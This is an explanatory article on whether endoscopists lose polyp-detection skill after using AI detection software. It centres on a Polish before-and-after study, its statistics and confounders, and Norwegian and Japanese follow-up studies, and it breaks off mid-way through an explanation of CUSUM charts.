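# Loss of clinical skill through reliance on AI: the evidence from endoscopy, and how alerting tools differ from resource-allocating tools

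## What do polyp-detection tools do, and what counts as losing skill?

Deskilling is the loss of a skill, typically after a machine has taken over part of the work. In medicine, the worry is that doctors who work with artificial intelligence (AI) become worse at the same task without it. The most direct clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a camera. Doctors already use software that marks possible growths on the screen during the procedure, and colonoscopy services were counting how often each doctor found a growth long before the software arrived.

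### How a colonoscopy works

Before a colonoscopy, the patient empties the bowel with laxatives. An endoscopist, the clinician who does the examination, then pushes a flexible tube with a light and a camera at its tip through the anus and along the colon to the caecum, the pouch where the small bowel joins the large. The endoscopist does most of the looking while slowly withdrawing the tube, inflating the bowel with gas, washing away residue and steering the tip to see behind folds and around bends.

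The endoscopist looks for polyps, which are growths on the bowel's inner lining (the mucosa). Some are harmless, but others are adenomas, benign growths that can develop into cancer. The endoscopist cuts polyps out with instruments passed down the tube, and a pathologist examines the tissue to identify the type.

Withdrawal time is the time from leaving the caecum to taking the tube out, usually excluding time spent removing polyps. A quick withdrawal leaves less time to inspect each fold, so anyone comparing detection rates between two periods or two groups of doctors needs to know whether withdrawal times also differed.

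Endoscopists miss many adenomas during colonoscopy. Researchers measure the miss rate with tandem colonoscopy, in which a patient has two examinations in a row and any adenoma found only on the second counts as missed on the first. Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, cite a pooled analysis of more than 15,000 such procedures in which the miss rate was 26% for adenomas overall and 34% for flat ones. The true rates are probably higher, because this method doesn't count adenomas missed on both examinations.

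An endoscopist can miss a polyp because it never appears on the screen, or because it appears and they don't recognise it. *Lower Adenoma Miss Rate of Computer-Aided Detection-Assisted Colonoscopy vs Routine White-Light Colonoscopy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a tandem study of 369 patients in Sichuan, makes this distinction at the start. Many polyps stay out of view because they lie in blind spots behind folds or at the colon's sharp bends. Flat and depressed growths are easy to overlook even when they are on the screen. Getting a polyp into view takes good handling of the colonoscope, patience and a clean bowel, while recognising it takes attention and a trained eye.

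### From video frame to box on the screen

Computer-aided detection (CADe) software helps endoscopists recognize polyps by marking possible ones on the live colonoscopy image. The endoscopist makes the decision.

A polyp-detection tool starts with a copy of the video signal. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a German trial, reports that the EndoMind system splits this signal into single frames and runs display, detection and recording in parallel, which minimizes the delay in the doctor's picture. Each frame goes to a neural network, a program that developers have tuned on thousands of images in which people had marked the polyps.

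Products differ in what the network calculates. EndoScreener, a Chinese system, calculates the probability that each pixel in the frame belongs to a polyp, which produces a kind of heat map. The software then draws a hollow blue box on the original image around the areas that score high, according to *Computer aided detection for laterally spreading tumors and sessile serrated adenomas*. The Korean system SmartEndo instead gives a probability to each candidate box. Once that probability passes 0.5, a green box appears and an alarm sounds, according to *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*.

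A lower cut-off catches more polyps but causes more false alarms. In tests on colonoscopy videos, EndoScreener's network wrongly flagged about 4.6% of the frames that contained no polyp. At 30 frames a second, that averages more than one false flag per second. Developers therefore add filters. The system in *Real-time colorectal polyp detection using a novel computer-aided detection system (CADe)* gives no signal until three consecutive frames have tested positive, which delays the alert by about a tenth of a second.

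The endoscopist then looks at the marked spot, perhaps washes it or moves closer, and decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it.

Spadaccini and colleagues describe CADe as a "second observer", but it can only detect polyps on mucosa that the endoscopist has brought into the camera's view. They add that it does less well with serrated lesions, a flat and subtle type of polyp that can also lead to cancer, possibly because the training images included too few of them. When no box appears, the bowel wall may be clean, a polyp may be hidden behind a fold, or the software may have missed a polyp in full view, and the display does not distinguish between these cases.

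An alerting tool, such as CADe, draws a clinician's attention to a finding or a patient and leaves the action to the clinician. The output of a resource-allocating tool determines, wholly or by default, who receives a limited bed, organ, service or payment. For example, a score might rank patients waiting for a donor liver, with the next suitable organ going to the top-ranked patient unless someone intervenes.

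### How services measure detection

The standard measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Strictly, the ADR covers only screening colonoscopies, which are done in people without symptoms or a history of polyps, but researchers often calculate it for other colonoscopies too. The European minimum is 25%. American societies raised their minimum to 35% in 2024 (*Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic*).

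The ADR reflects both how thoroughly an endoscopist inspects the mucosa and how well they recognise subtle growths, according to the 2026 review *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition*. A fall in ADR alone therefore does not show whether inspection or recognition has got worse.

ADR also depends on the patients. Older people and men have more adenomas, so a clinic that starts to see younger patients will record a lower ADR even if its endoscopists are as skilled as before.

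The detection rate is also noisy for a single doctor. If a doctor's true rate is 30%, the observed rate over 200 examinations will usually fall between about 24% and 36% by chance alone. A drop of six points between one set of 200 and the next would be weak evidence that the doctor's skill had changed, so studies of deskilling pool many endoscopists.

Norway's national quality registry, Gastronet, records PDR-5 as a stand-in for ADR, according to *Differences in colonoscopy performance among four endoscopy centers in Western Norway*. PDR-5 is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Unlike ADR, it excludes a patient whose only growth is a 3 mm adenoma and includes a patient whose only growth is a harmless 6 mm polyp. If endoscopists began to overlook only the tiniest adenomas, their ADR would fall, but their PDR-5 might not change.

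Size matters because some adenomas are more dangerous than others. An adenoma is called advanced if it is at least 10 mm across, has a finger-like ("villous") structure under the microscope, or contains severely abnormal cells, all of which make cancer more likely. Earlier studies summarised in *Advanced Adenoma and Long-Term Risk of Colorectal Cancer, Cancer-Related Mortality, and Mortality* (Shaukat, Goffredo and colleagues, 2025) link advanced adenomas to a higher risk of colorectal cancer over the following 5 to 15 years. The link is less clear for other adenomas, but ADR gives both kinds the same weight.

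### What a doctor's detection rate predicts

Health services watch the ADR because it predicts which patients will later develop cancer. The classic evidence comes from *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, in which Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014) studied 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 gastroenterologists at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a large American health system. They looked for interval cancers, which are colorectal cancers diagnosed between six months and ten years after the examination. The gastroenterologists' ADRs ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%, a sevenfold difference.

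Corley and colleagues sorted the doctors into fifths by ADR. Patients of doctors in the lowest fifth developed 9.8 interval cancers per 10,000 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year), compared with 4.8 in the highest fifth. After adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses and the reason for the examination, patients of doctors in the highest fifth had a 48% lower risk of an interval cancer and a 62% lower risk of a fatal one than patients of doctors in the lowest fifth. Each additional percentage point of ADR was associated with a 3% lower risk of interval cancer, and the researchers saw no level at which the benefit stopped.

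That study compared different doctors. Doctors with high ADRs may also do other things better, such as removing polyps completely. If so, raising a doctor's ADR would not produce the full difference in outcomes. Pilonis, Spychalski and colleagues (2025), in *Adenoma Detection Rates by Physicians and Subsequent Colorectal Cancer Risk*, examined the effect of raising ADR more directly by following changes in individual doctors' rates. They studied 789 physicians in the Polish screening programme and 485,615 patients, with a median follow-up of 10.2 years.

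Among physicians who started with an ADR below 26%, patients of those who improved had 31.8 cancers per 100,000 person-years, compared with 40.7 for patients of those who did not. The difference is about nine cancers per 10,000 patients over ten years. Among physicians who started above 26%, the rates were 23.4 and 22.5, which were not significantly different.

Raising detection above 26% may still benefit patients. The confidence interval in the upper group includes a benefit of about six fewer cancers per 100,000 person-years, and *Key quality indicators in colonoscopy*, a review, cites later Kaiser data in which the 3% rule continued to hold as ADRs rose above 40%. In both data sets, differences at the lower end of the range matter for patients.

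Neither study looked separately at doctors whose ADR fell. Pilonis and colleagues compared doctors whose ADR rose with everyone else, including those whose ADR stayed the same and any whose ADR fell. If the 3% rule also applied to declines, a six-point fall in a doctor's ADR would raise patients' risk of interval cancer by roughly a fifth. This extrapolates from differences between doctors to a change in one doctor, so I would not rely on the exact number.

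### Aided performance, unaided performance and lost skill

Arguments about AI and skill often run together four things that need different evidence.

Performance with AI is how well the clinician and the software perform together. Randomised trials of CADe mostly measure this, and they usually find a gain. In a meta-analysis of 44 trials that Spadaccini and colleagues cite, ADR was 44.7% with CADe and 36.7% without it.

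Unaided performance is how well a clinician does the task without seeing the AI's detection boxes. The software may still be running, as in the German EndoMind trial, which ran it in both groups but displayed the detections in only one.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill a clinician once had, shown by worse performance when AI is absent, so one measurement of unaided performance cannot establish it. Researchers need measurements from before and after the AI was introduced, and some reason to believe that the patients and working conditions stayed the same. Budzyń and colleagues in Poland made such a comparison for colonoscopies done without AI and found an ADR of 28.4% before its introduction and 22.4% after, according to Healthcare in Europe, a medical news outlet. Spadaccini and colleagues define deskilling as erosion of skill "due to the over-reliance on automated systems", which includes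 the cause in the definition. It is safer to establish the decline first and examine its cause separately.

Never-skilling is the failure of a trainee to acquire a skill because AI did that part of the work during training. Researchers can't measure it by comparing a trainee's performance before and after using AI, because the trainee never had the skill to lose. They need to compare trainees who learned with AI to trainees who learned without it, testing both groups unaided. A trainee could have an excellent ADR with the AI's boxes on screen and still have learned little about spotting a flat adenoma.

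Suppose an endoscopist has an ADR of 30% before her hospital buys CADe. A year later, her ADR is 36% with CADe and 25% without it. The 11-point difference between the later rates overstates her improvement, because five of those points come from the drop in her unassisted ADR. Her patients do better than before while the system is running, but worse when it is off.

Automation bias, another separate problem, is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, without enough checking. An endoscopist who removes a harmless bump because the software put a box around it shows automation bias, and so does one who hurries past a fold because no box appeared. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* (Ho, Qian and colleagues, 2025) also lists over-reliance and deskilling as separate concerns. Automation bias occurs while the AI is on and requires no loss of skill.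 The same endoscopist might inspect that fold properly when the system is down. Years of hurrying past folds might wear the skill away, but a study in which the AI is never switched off could not detect the loss.

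## Did experienced endoscopists find fewer adenomas once AI arrived?

To find out whether doctors have lost skill, researchers have to watch them work without AI. They could do this at four endoscopy centres in Poland, where the AI ran on some days and not on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared what the same 19 doctors found without AI before and after the software arrived. Their adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

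The Polish study appeared in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites it as the only direct evidence of deskilling its search found. Later studies in Norway and Japan found no decline, so the case for deskilling depends heavily on how reliable the Polish result is.

### How the study worked

The four centres belonged to ACCEPT (Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention), a randomised trial of AI in screening colonoscopy. The date determined whether a patient got AI, because the processor came on automatically only on certain days. The same schedule applied to the centres' diagnostic colonoscopies, for example in people with bleeding or a history of polyps. Budzyń and colleagues studied these diagnostic patients.

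The software was Olympus's ENDO-AID, which draws a green box around a possible polyp. The centres began using it between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The "before" period started on 8 September 2021 and the "after" period ended on 9 March 2022, so each lasted about three months. The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. They also left out any doctor who had not worked in both periods.

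The 19 who remained were 16 physicians and three surgeons. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years.

ACCEPT randomised patients between AI days and non-AI days, but only after the software had arrived. The main result comes from a before-and-after comparison within the trial, which was observational rather than randomised. The researchers designed this comparison afterwards and took the data from written examination reports.

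### The six-point fall

Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.43% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they did so in 22.38% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.05 percentage points. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

The 95% confidence interval follows from the same counts. The standard error of the difference is

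$$\sqrt{\frac{0.284 \times 0.716}{795} + \frac{0.224 \times 0.776}{648}} \approx 0.0229,$$

or 2.29 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 6.05 gives a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 points, which matches the published interval. If the true rate had not changed, a gap this large would turn up by chance in fewer than one comparison in a hundred (p = 0.0089). But the interval is wide. A fall of two points would be a minor matter for most services, while a fall of ten would be alarming.

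Budzyń and colleagues also fitted a regression model that gave each doctor a separate baseline and adjusted for the patient's sex, age group and alarm symptoms such as weight loss or anaemia. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89), which is a 31% reduction in the odds of detection, not in the number of detections. The odds are the number of patients with a detected adenoma divided by the number without one, which was 226/569, or 0.40, before the AI arrived. Multiplying by 0.69 gives 0.27, which corresponds to an ADR of about 21.5%. The unadjusted odds ratio was 0.70, so the adjustment made almost no difference.

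As described, the model assumes that the AI's arrival had the same effect on every doctor. Because just 19 doctors did all of these examinations, the true uncertainty is greater than the reported interval shows if some of them changed a lot and others hardly at all.

The ADR on days when the AI was on, which news reports mostly left out, was 25.3% (186 of 734 patients). That is three percentage points above the rate on AI-off days in the same months and three below the rate before the centres had any AI, but neither difference is statistically significant. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist at the University of Pennsylvania, said in UCSF's *Editor's Pick* that the study showed AI can boost ADR when it is on. That fairly describes the later months alone, but the ADR with AI was no higher than it had been before AI arrived.

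Counting AI-on and AI-off days together, the doctors found adenomas in 331 of 1,382 later patients, or 24.0%, compared with 28.4% before AI arrived. The doctors may have lost skill, lowering their unaided detection rate by six percentage points, with AI restoring three of them. Something else may instead have lowered detection in every colonoscopy that winter, while AI added its usual few points. The counts fit both explanations equally well, so the case for deskilling depends on whether the earlier and later patients were alike.

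### Which doctors and centres changed

The fall in unaided ADR varied widely between subgroups, as the table shows. The later figures for the centres come from subtracting the "before" counts from the published totals, and the intervals come from the raw counts.

| Group | Before AI | After AI, unaided | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 endoscopists | 226/795 (28.4%) | 145/648 (22.4%) | −6.0 (−10.5 to −1.6) |
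| 14 male endoscopists | 148/587 (25.2%) | 106/474 (22.4%) | −2.9 (−8.0 to +2.3) |
| 5 female endoscopists | 78/208 (37.5%) | 39/174 (22.4%) | −15.1 (−24.1 to −6.0) |
| 16 physicians | 199/671 (29.7%) | 135/574 (23.5%) | −6.1 (−11.0 to −1.2) |
| 3 surgeons | 27/124 (21.8%) | 10/74 (13.5%) | −8.3 (−18.9 to +2.4) |
| Centre 1 | 58/197 (29.4%) | 33/157 (21.0%) | −8.4 (−17.4 to +0.6) |
| Centre 2 | 43/198 (21.7%) | 23/110 (20.9%) | −0.8 (−10.3 to +8.7) |
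| Centre 3 | 79/199 (39.7%) | 53/192 (27.6%) | −12.1 (−21.4 to −2.8) |
| Centre 4 | 46/201 (22.9%) | 36/189 (19.0%) | −3.8 (−11.9 to +4.2) |

Two of these intervals differ from the printed ones, which contain sign errors. The journal gives the surgeons' interval as −18.9 to −2.4 instead of −18.9 to 2.4, which makes the fall among the three surgeons look statistically significant when it isn't. It gives the upper end of Centre 3's interval as 2.8 instead of −2.8, which makes a significant fall look non-significant.

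The five female endoscopists did just over a quarter of the later unaided colonoscopies but account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Their detection rate started well above that of their male colleagues and fell to the same level. The difference between the women's fall and the men's is about 2.3 standard errors, which would seldom arise by chance in a single planned comparison but is less surprising among this many subgroups. Budzyń and colleagues do not explain why AI would affect women more, and they call for more research. The large falls among female endoscopists and at Centre 3 may also reflect the same few people.

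Without Centre 3, the ADR still falls by 4.5 percentage points, from 24.7% to 20.2%, but the confidence interval now runs from a fall of 9.5 points to a rise of 0.6. Centre 3 therefore doesn't account for the whole fall, but the fall is statistically significant only when that centre is included.

Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News, in an article carried by The Hospitalist, that a fall in several centres and among most endoscopists "points to a genuine change in behavior". ADR fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved. The individual results are weak evidence, though, because the average doctor contributed about 42 unaided colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 34 after, so a doctor's ADR could move by nearly 20 points in either direction by chance. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University, said in the same article that his own rate might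 vary by eight points or more by chance in such a small dataset, but he still called the result "certainly a signal".

Siddique drew a stronger conclusion from the subgroups, that the best performers are at the greatest risk of deskilling. Centres 1 and 3 started with the highest detection rates and fell furthest, but Budzyń and colleagues suggest regression to the mean as an explanation. A centre with an unusually high rate over three months has probably had some luck as well as skill, so its rate will tend to be lower over the next three months even if nothing has changed.

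Regression to the mean weakens the claim about top performers much more than it weakens the evidence for an overall fall. It applies when someone picks a group because its first measurement was high, and there's no sign that anyone chose these four centres for their detection rates in the autumn of 2021.

### Did they miss the adenomas that matter?

The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was almost the same before AI arrived (0.062) and after (0.063). The doctors found six cancers in the earlier patients and eight in the later ones. Total adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.071).

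*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on AI and human judgement, argues that these results are hard to reconcile with a genuine loss of skill. That argument fails for total adenomas, which fell by the same fifth per colonoscopy as the ADR, because patients with at least one adenoma had an average of 1.91 before AI arrived and 1.92 after. The fall in the total wasn't statistically significant because the number of adenomas found varies more from patient to patient than whether any were found.

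The advanced adenomas are a better argument, but doctors found only about 90 across the two periods. The interval for the change runs from about −0.03 to +0.03 per colonoscopy, or roughly half the starting rate in either direction. If doctors had missed a fifth of the advanced adenomas they used to find, this study would probably not have detected it.

Siddique's explanation is that cancers and large polyps are easier to see, so a less attentive doctor misses the small ones first. That fits the numbers, and a fall concentrated in small adenomas would be less dangerous than one spread across all sizes. Detection of advanced adenomas stayed flat, which is also slight evidence against the later patients simply being healthier, since healthier patients should have had fewer advanced adenomas too.

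### Were the later patients different?

Johan Hulleman, a Manchester University researcher who studies how people rely on AI, suggested to the American broadcaster NPR that differences in the patients' ages might explain the drop (*Research suggests doctors might quickly become dependent on AI*, Michigan Public, 2025). He added that nobody knows how many polyps the patients had. Tandem colonoscopies would have given an estimate of the miss rate in each period. Romańczyk, who led the research, told the same reporter that he believes the drop is real, but accepted that there were many variables his team could not control.

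Patient age is the obvious possible confounder, since the median was 62 before AI was introduced and 59 after. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age using only two groups, under 60 and 60 or over, so their model treats a patient of 30 the same as a patient of 59.

The adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 14.8% in patients under 60 and 35.6% in older patients. Typical ages in the two groups were about 45 and 70, so the ADR rose by roughly 0.8 points per year of age. If every later patient had been three years younger, the ADR would have been about 2.5 points lower, and the crude adjustment for age would have removed some of that difference. Age therefore probably explains part of the six-point fall, but not all of it.

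The share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which should have raised the adenoma detection rate. Doctors also used sedation more often in the later period, and Budzyń and colleagues say this would typically raise detection too. Their data give little support for that, since the rate was 25.9% with sedation and 25.1% without.

When they split the patients by age and sex together, ADR fell by between 6.7 and 8.1 points in three of the four groups. In men of 60 and over, the group with the most adenomas to find, it rose by 1.6 points. This last group is small, and its true change could easily have been a fall of the same size as the others. (The printed interval, −9.8 to 3.0, isn't centred on 1.6 and has probably lost a digit from 13.0.)

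The reason for the colonoscopy is a bigger gap in the data. It was unknown for 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones, so no model could adjust for it in those patients. The regression model grouped them with people under surveillance for earlier polyps and people with a positive stool test, though these groups may have very different chances of having an adenoma. The known reasons look broadly similar in the two periods. The published table gives p = 0.0090 for the difference in reasons, but recalculating it from the counts gives about 0.09.

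Margaret Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, says in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that it isn't clear whether all of the later non-AI patients were assigned to that group at random. The patient counts from before the AI arrived are also odd, with the four centres contributing 197, 198, 199 and 201. Even if the centres had identical average workloads, counts this close would occur by chance well under 1% of the time. One explanation is that the researchers drew about 200 records from each centre, although they describe including every eligible diagnostic colonoscopy. There may be a harmless reason, but how they chose the records could affect the baseline.

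The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 after. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier and more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the Polish screening programme stopping on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more diagnostic patients from the waiting list. They list this as a possible confounder but do not correct for it.

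The waiting list is a more serious part of this objection than fatigue. People who had been waiting for a routine appointment may have had fewer adenomas than people the centres had fitted in during the autumn, and the study has no measure of that difference beyond age, sex and the incomplete list of reasons. Fatigue is less convincing because the figures cover only diagnostic colonoscopies. The doctors were no longer doing screening ones, so their total workload may have grown much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies did.

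The researchers had no data on withdrawal times, which would have helped explain the fall in adenoma detection. If doctors were withdrawing the tube faster in early 2022, this could have been because their lists were fuller, in which case the fall has little to do with AI, or because they had become used to having software monitor the screen, in which case the faster withdrawal would be part of the harm from AI. Zhou considers the missing data an important weakness, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the limitation.

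She also notes that the overall ADR of 25.7% is below the American target of 35%, so the result may not apply to American endoscopists. The comparison is a little unfair to the Polish doctors, because their patients were having diagnostic colonoscopies, a quarter were 45 or younger, and the researchers counted everyone, including patients with incomplete examinations or badly prepared bowels.

The study had no comparison centres, which could have settled much of this argument. If ADR had also fallen between the autumn and the winter at similar Polish centres without AI, the likely cause would be the suspension of screening or the season. If their rates had held steady, the case against AI would be much stronger. No single objection seems large enough to explain a six-point fall, but several small ones together could explain a fall of two or three points. The confidence interval extends down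 to a fall of 1.6 points.

### Lost skill or changed habits?

Even if the fall was real and the AI caused it, three months is a short time to lose a skill that took decades to build, as both Hulleman and Osmani pointed out. Osmani thought the doctors might instead have changed their habits in a way that hurt their performance when the AI was off.

The doctors' limited exposure to AI makes this more plausible. The later period includes 734 colonoscopies with AI, an average of 39 per doctor. The doctors had also used AI in some of the excluded early examinations and in screening patients, but the total was still small compared with the thousands of colonoscopies they had done without it.

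Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months, so the passage of time alone probably does not explain the fall. But if their skill was that stable, it is hard to see how a few dozen AI-assisted examinations could have worn it away. A quick change in how the doctors paid attention fits the short period better. Romańczyk himself suggested to NPR that doctors subconsciously wait for the green box.

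A habit of that kind might disappear after a few weeks without AI, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. The study, which ended in March 2022, did not include a period when the centres removed the AI and watched for recovery. *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, a Czech news article on Centrum.cz that paraphrases an interview with Romańczyk, reports that his team could not tell whether the doctors saw less or examined patients differently, and did not check whether the fall was reversible. The article is a weak source, but its account fits the study's design.

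The journal printed letters about the study in December 2025, with a reply from Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the six-point fall but object to reading it as a reason to retreat from AI. They call the change "skill reallocation", meaning that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to something else. An endoscopist with CADe might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

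Doctors could reasonably have redirected the attention that AI freed, but the Polish numbers give this explanation little support. If they had put that attention to good use, their results with AI should have been better than before it arrived, but their adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 25.3% with AI, compared with 28.4% before. The benefit might have appeared in something the study did not measure, such as better decisions about which polyps to remove. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori do not discuss reallocation, and point instead to pilots whose manual flying suffered under heavy automation and to experiments on where endoscopists look.

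Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, gastroenterologists at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, wrote about serrated lesions, which CADe detects less well. Budzyń and colleagues had left sessile serrated lesions out of the ADR to match the definition used in the large studies linking ADR to later cancer. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues agree that the fall might have been larger with these lesions included, because finding them takes more mental effort, but this is a guess that they say needs testing. Kyle Lam had asked about less experienced endoscopists, and they answer that there is too little evidence to say.

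In their reply, Budzyń and Romańczyk describe the study as hypothesis-generating and call for clinical studies to establish "whether this effect is genuine". This is more cautious than what they had told GI & Hepatology News about a genuine change in behaviour.

### Were earlier trials measuring weakened doctors?

If unaided detection does fall after exposure to AI, many randomised trials of CADe may have overstated its benefit. In a typical trial, the same endoscopists examine some patients with the software and others without it, and the patients examined without it represent ordinary care. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they may represent it poorly, because endoscopists who use AI in half their examinations may do worse in the other half than if they had never used it.

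In their data, the ADR after the AI arrived was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it. A trial that began then would have shown a gain of about three points from AI, even though the rate with AI was about three points lower than the same doctors' rate a few months earlier.

In the meta-analysis of 44 trials, CADe raised ADR by eight points. If the unaided doctors in those trials had lost six points, as in Poland, that loss would account for three-quarters of the gain. This calculation isn't yet justified, because it assumes both that AI caused the Polish fall and that the same fall happened among other doctors with different patients.

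Zhou considers the idea hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether the endoscopists who worked without CADe had also been using it. Any trials in which they had never used it could serve as a test. If the idea is right, the apparent benefit of CADe should be smaller in those trials. In trials where doctors switched between working with and without CADe, their unaided ADR should have drifted downwards as the trial went on.

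In the reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori add that many observational studies of CADe have found no benefit, unlike the randomised trials. Their hypothesis would predict this in studies whose comparison data came from before the software arrived, when the doctors' habits were still intact. Another possible reason is that doctors in a trial know researchers are counting the polyps they find, and may respond to the boxes more carefully than they would on an ordinary day.

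Zhou's unit at Stanford tried a CADe system for three months and found an ADR of 40.1% with it and 41.8% without, a difference well within chance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that this result complicates the deskilling story, because doctors can hardly come to depend on a tool that doesn't help them. They could, though, if they look less carefully because they expect the software to mark polyps. The polyps they miss could then cancel out the ones the software finds, and the ADR wouldn't fall until someone turned the software off.

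## Have other studies found the same decline?

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian team (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists before they had CADe, while they used it, and after it was turned off. The six experienced endoscopists found polyps about as often after using CADe as before they had it. Unaided detection also did not decline at a Japanese hospital that used CADe in half its rooms for three years.

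These results make a large, lasting loss less likely, but neither study repeated the Polish one. They measured different things at different times, and each could have missed a modest decline. Yuichi Mori worked on all three studies, so rivalry between research groups doesn't explain the disagreement.

### Before, during and after CADe in Norway

The Norwegian trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025 at three outpatient clinics in Bergen: a university hospital, a local hospital and a busy endoscopy practice. The endoscopists all went through three phases in the same order, each aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies without CADe, then 100 with it, then 100 without it again. Together they did 5,013. They switched on the software, GI Genius, themselves, usually as they began to withdraw the tube.

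The data came from the national registry, Gastronet, so the main outcome was PDR-5, the detection rate for polyps of 5 mm or larger. Pedersen and colleagues excluded patients referred by the national screening programme after a positive stool test, because detection rates are much higher in screening.

Endoscopists counted as experienced if they had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies. The six experienced endoscopists had a PDR-5 of 28.3% before CADe (304 of 1,075 patients), 26.7% with it (291 of 1,088) and 27.2% after it was removed (284 of 1,045). The seven less experienced endoscopists showed no significant loss after CADe was removed either.

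For the experienced group, the change from before to after is a fall of 1.1 points. Its 95% confidence interval, in percentage points, is

$$-1.1 \pm 196\sqrt{\frac{0.283 \times 0.717}{1075} + \frac{0.272 \times 0.728}{1045}} \approx -1.1 \pm 3.8,$$

which runs from a fall of 4.9 points to a rise of 2.7. The interval excludes a six-point fall like the Polish one, but a fall of four points fits comfortably inside it. That would mean missing a polyp in one of every seven patients in whom the doctors used to find one.

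This calculation treats the colonoscopies as independent, but only six doctors did them, and their rates changed in different directions. One doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, though the 27.7% is based on only 47 colonoscopies. Giving each doctor equal weight produces an average rise of 0.5 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of about 7 to a rise of about 8. The trial is therefore fairly informative about these six doctors, but much less so about experienced endoscopists in general.

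Pedersen and colleagues describe three of the six as "deskilled" and the other three as "upskilled". Those labels are too strong, because most of the individual changes could easily be due to chance.

The mix of patients also changed a little. The share of the experienced group's patients who were under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer fell from 11.4% to 8.0%. About half of surveillance patients had a polyp of 5 mm or more, compared with about a quarter of patients with symptoms. Applying the average rate for each reason for examination to the two mixes predicts a fall of about 0.6 points with no change in skill, which is roughly half the observed fall. The published odds ratio for the experienced group, 0.93 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12), adjusts for differences between doctors but not for this change in patients.

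Pedersen and colleagues designed their study to detect a gain, not to rule out a loss. They expected CADe to raise PDR-5 by five points and the gain to last after CADe was removed, and they chose the number of colonoscopies on that basis. To show that performance has not declined, researchers normally decide in advance how large a loss they would tolerate, then recruit enough patients to exclude a loss that large.

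CADe also did not help the experienced doctors while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the software and used it half-heartedly, and report that some endoscopists found the alert sound disturbing. Doctors who pay little attention to the boxes are unlikely to become dependent on them. However, the six doctors were nominally more exposed to CADe than those in Poland. They each did an average of 181 colonoscopies with it in an unbroken series, compared with 39 per doctor in the Polish data.

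### Three years at a Japanese hospital

In Japan, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied colonoscopies at Showa University Northern Yokohama Hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the endoscopy rooms had CADe, the hospital divided patients equally between the two kinds of room, and the doctors worked in both. This resembles the Polish arrangement of AI days and non-AI days.

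The researchers excluded 13,245 of 18,962 patients, including those with known polyps and those examined by novices. They then matched each patient examined with CADe to one examined without it by age, sex, reason for the examination and bowel preparation, which left 2,356 patients in each group. The ADR was 40.5% with CADe and 32.4% without it, according to a conference abstract on the same data, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025).

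That gap shows what CADe added during the examination. To look for deskilling, the researchers tracked the results of the unaided colonoscopies over time with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. A CUSUM is a running score that rises after each failure and drops after each success, so the line falls when a doctor is doing well. The size of each rise or drop depends on the standard the analyst chooses.

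Suppose the standard is an ADR of 25%. Finding an adenoma then lowers the score by 0.75, and finding none raises it by 0.25. A doctor who finds adenomas in exactly a quarter of her patients ends up where she started. In general, the expected change in the score after $n$ colonoscopies is

$$n(a - r),$$

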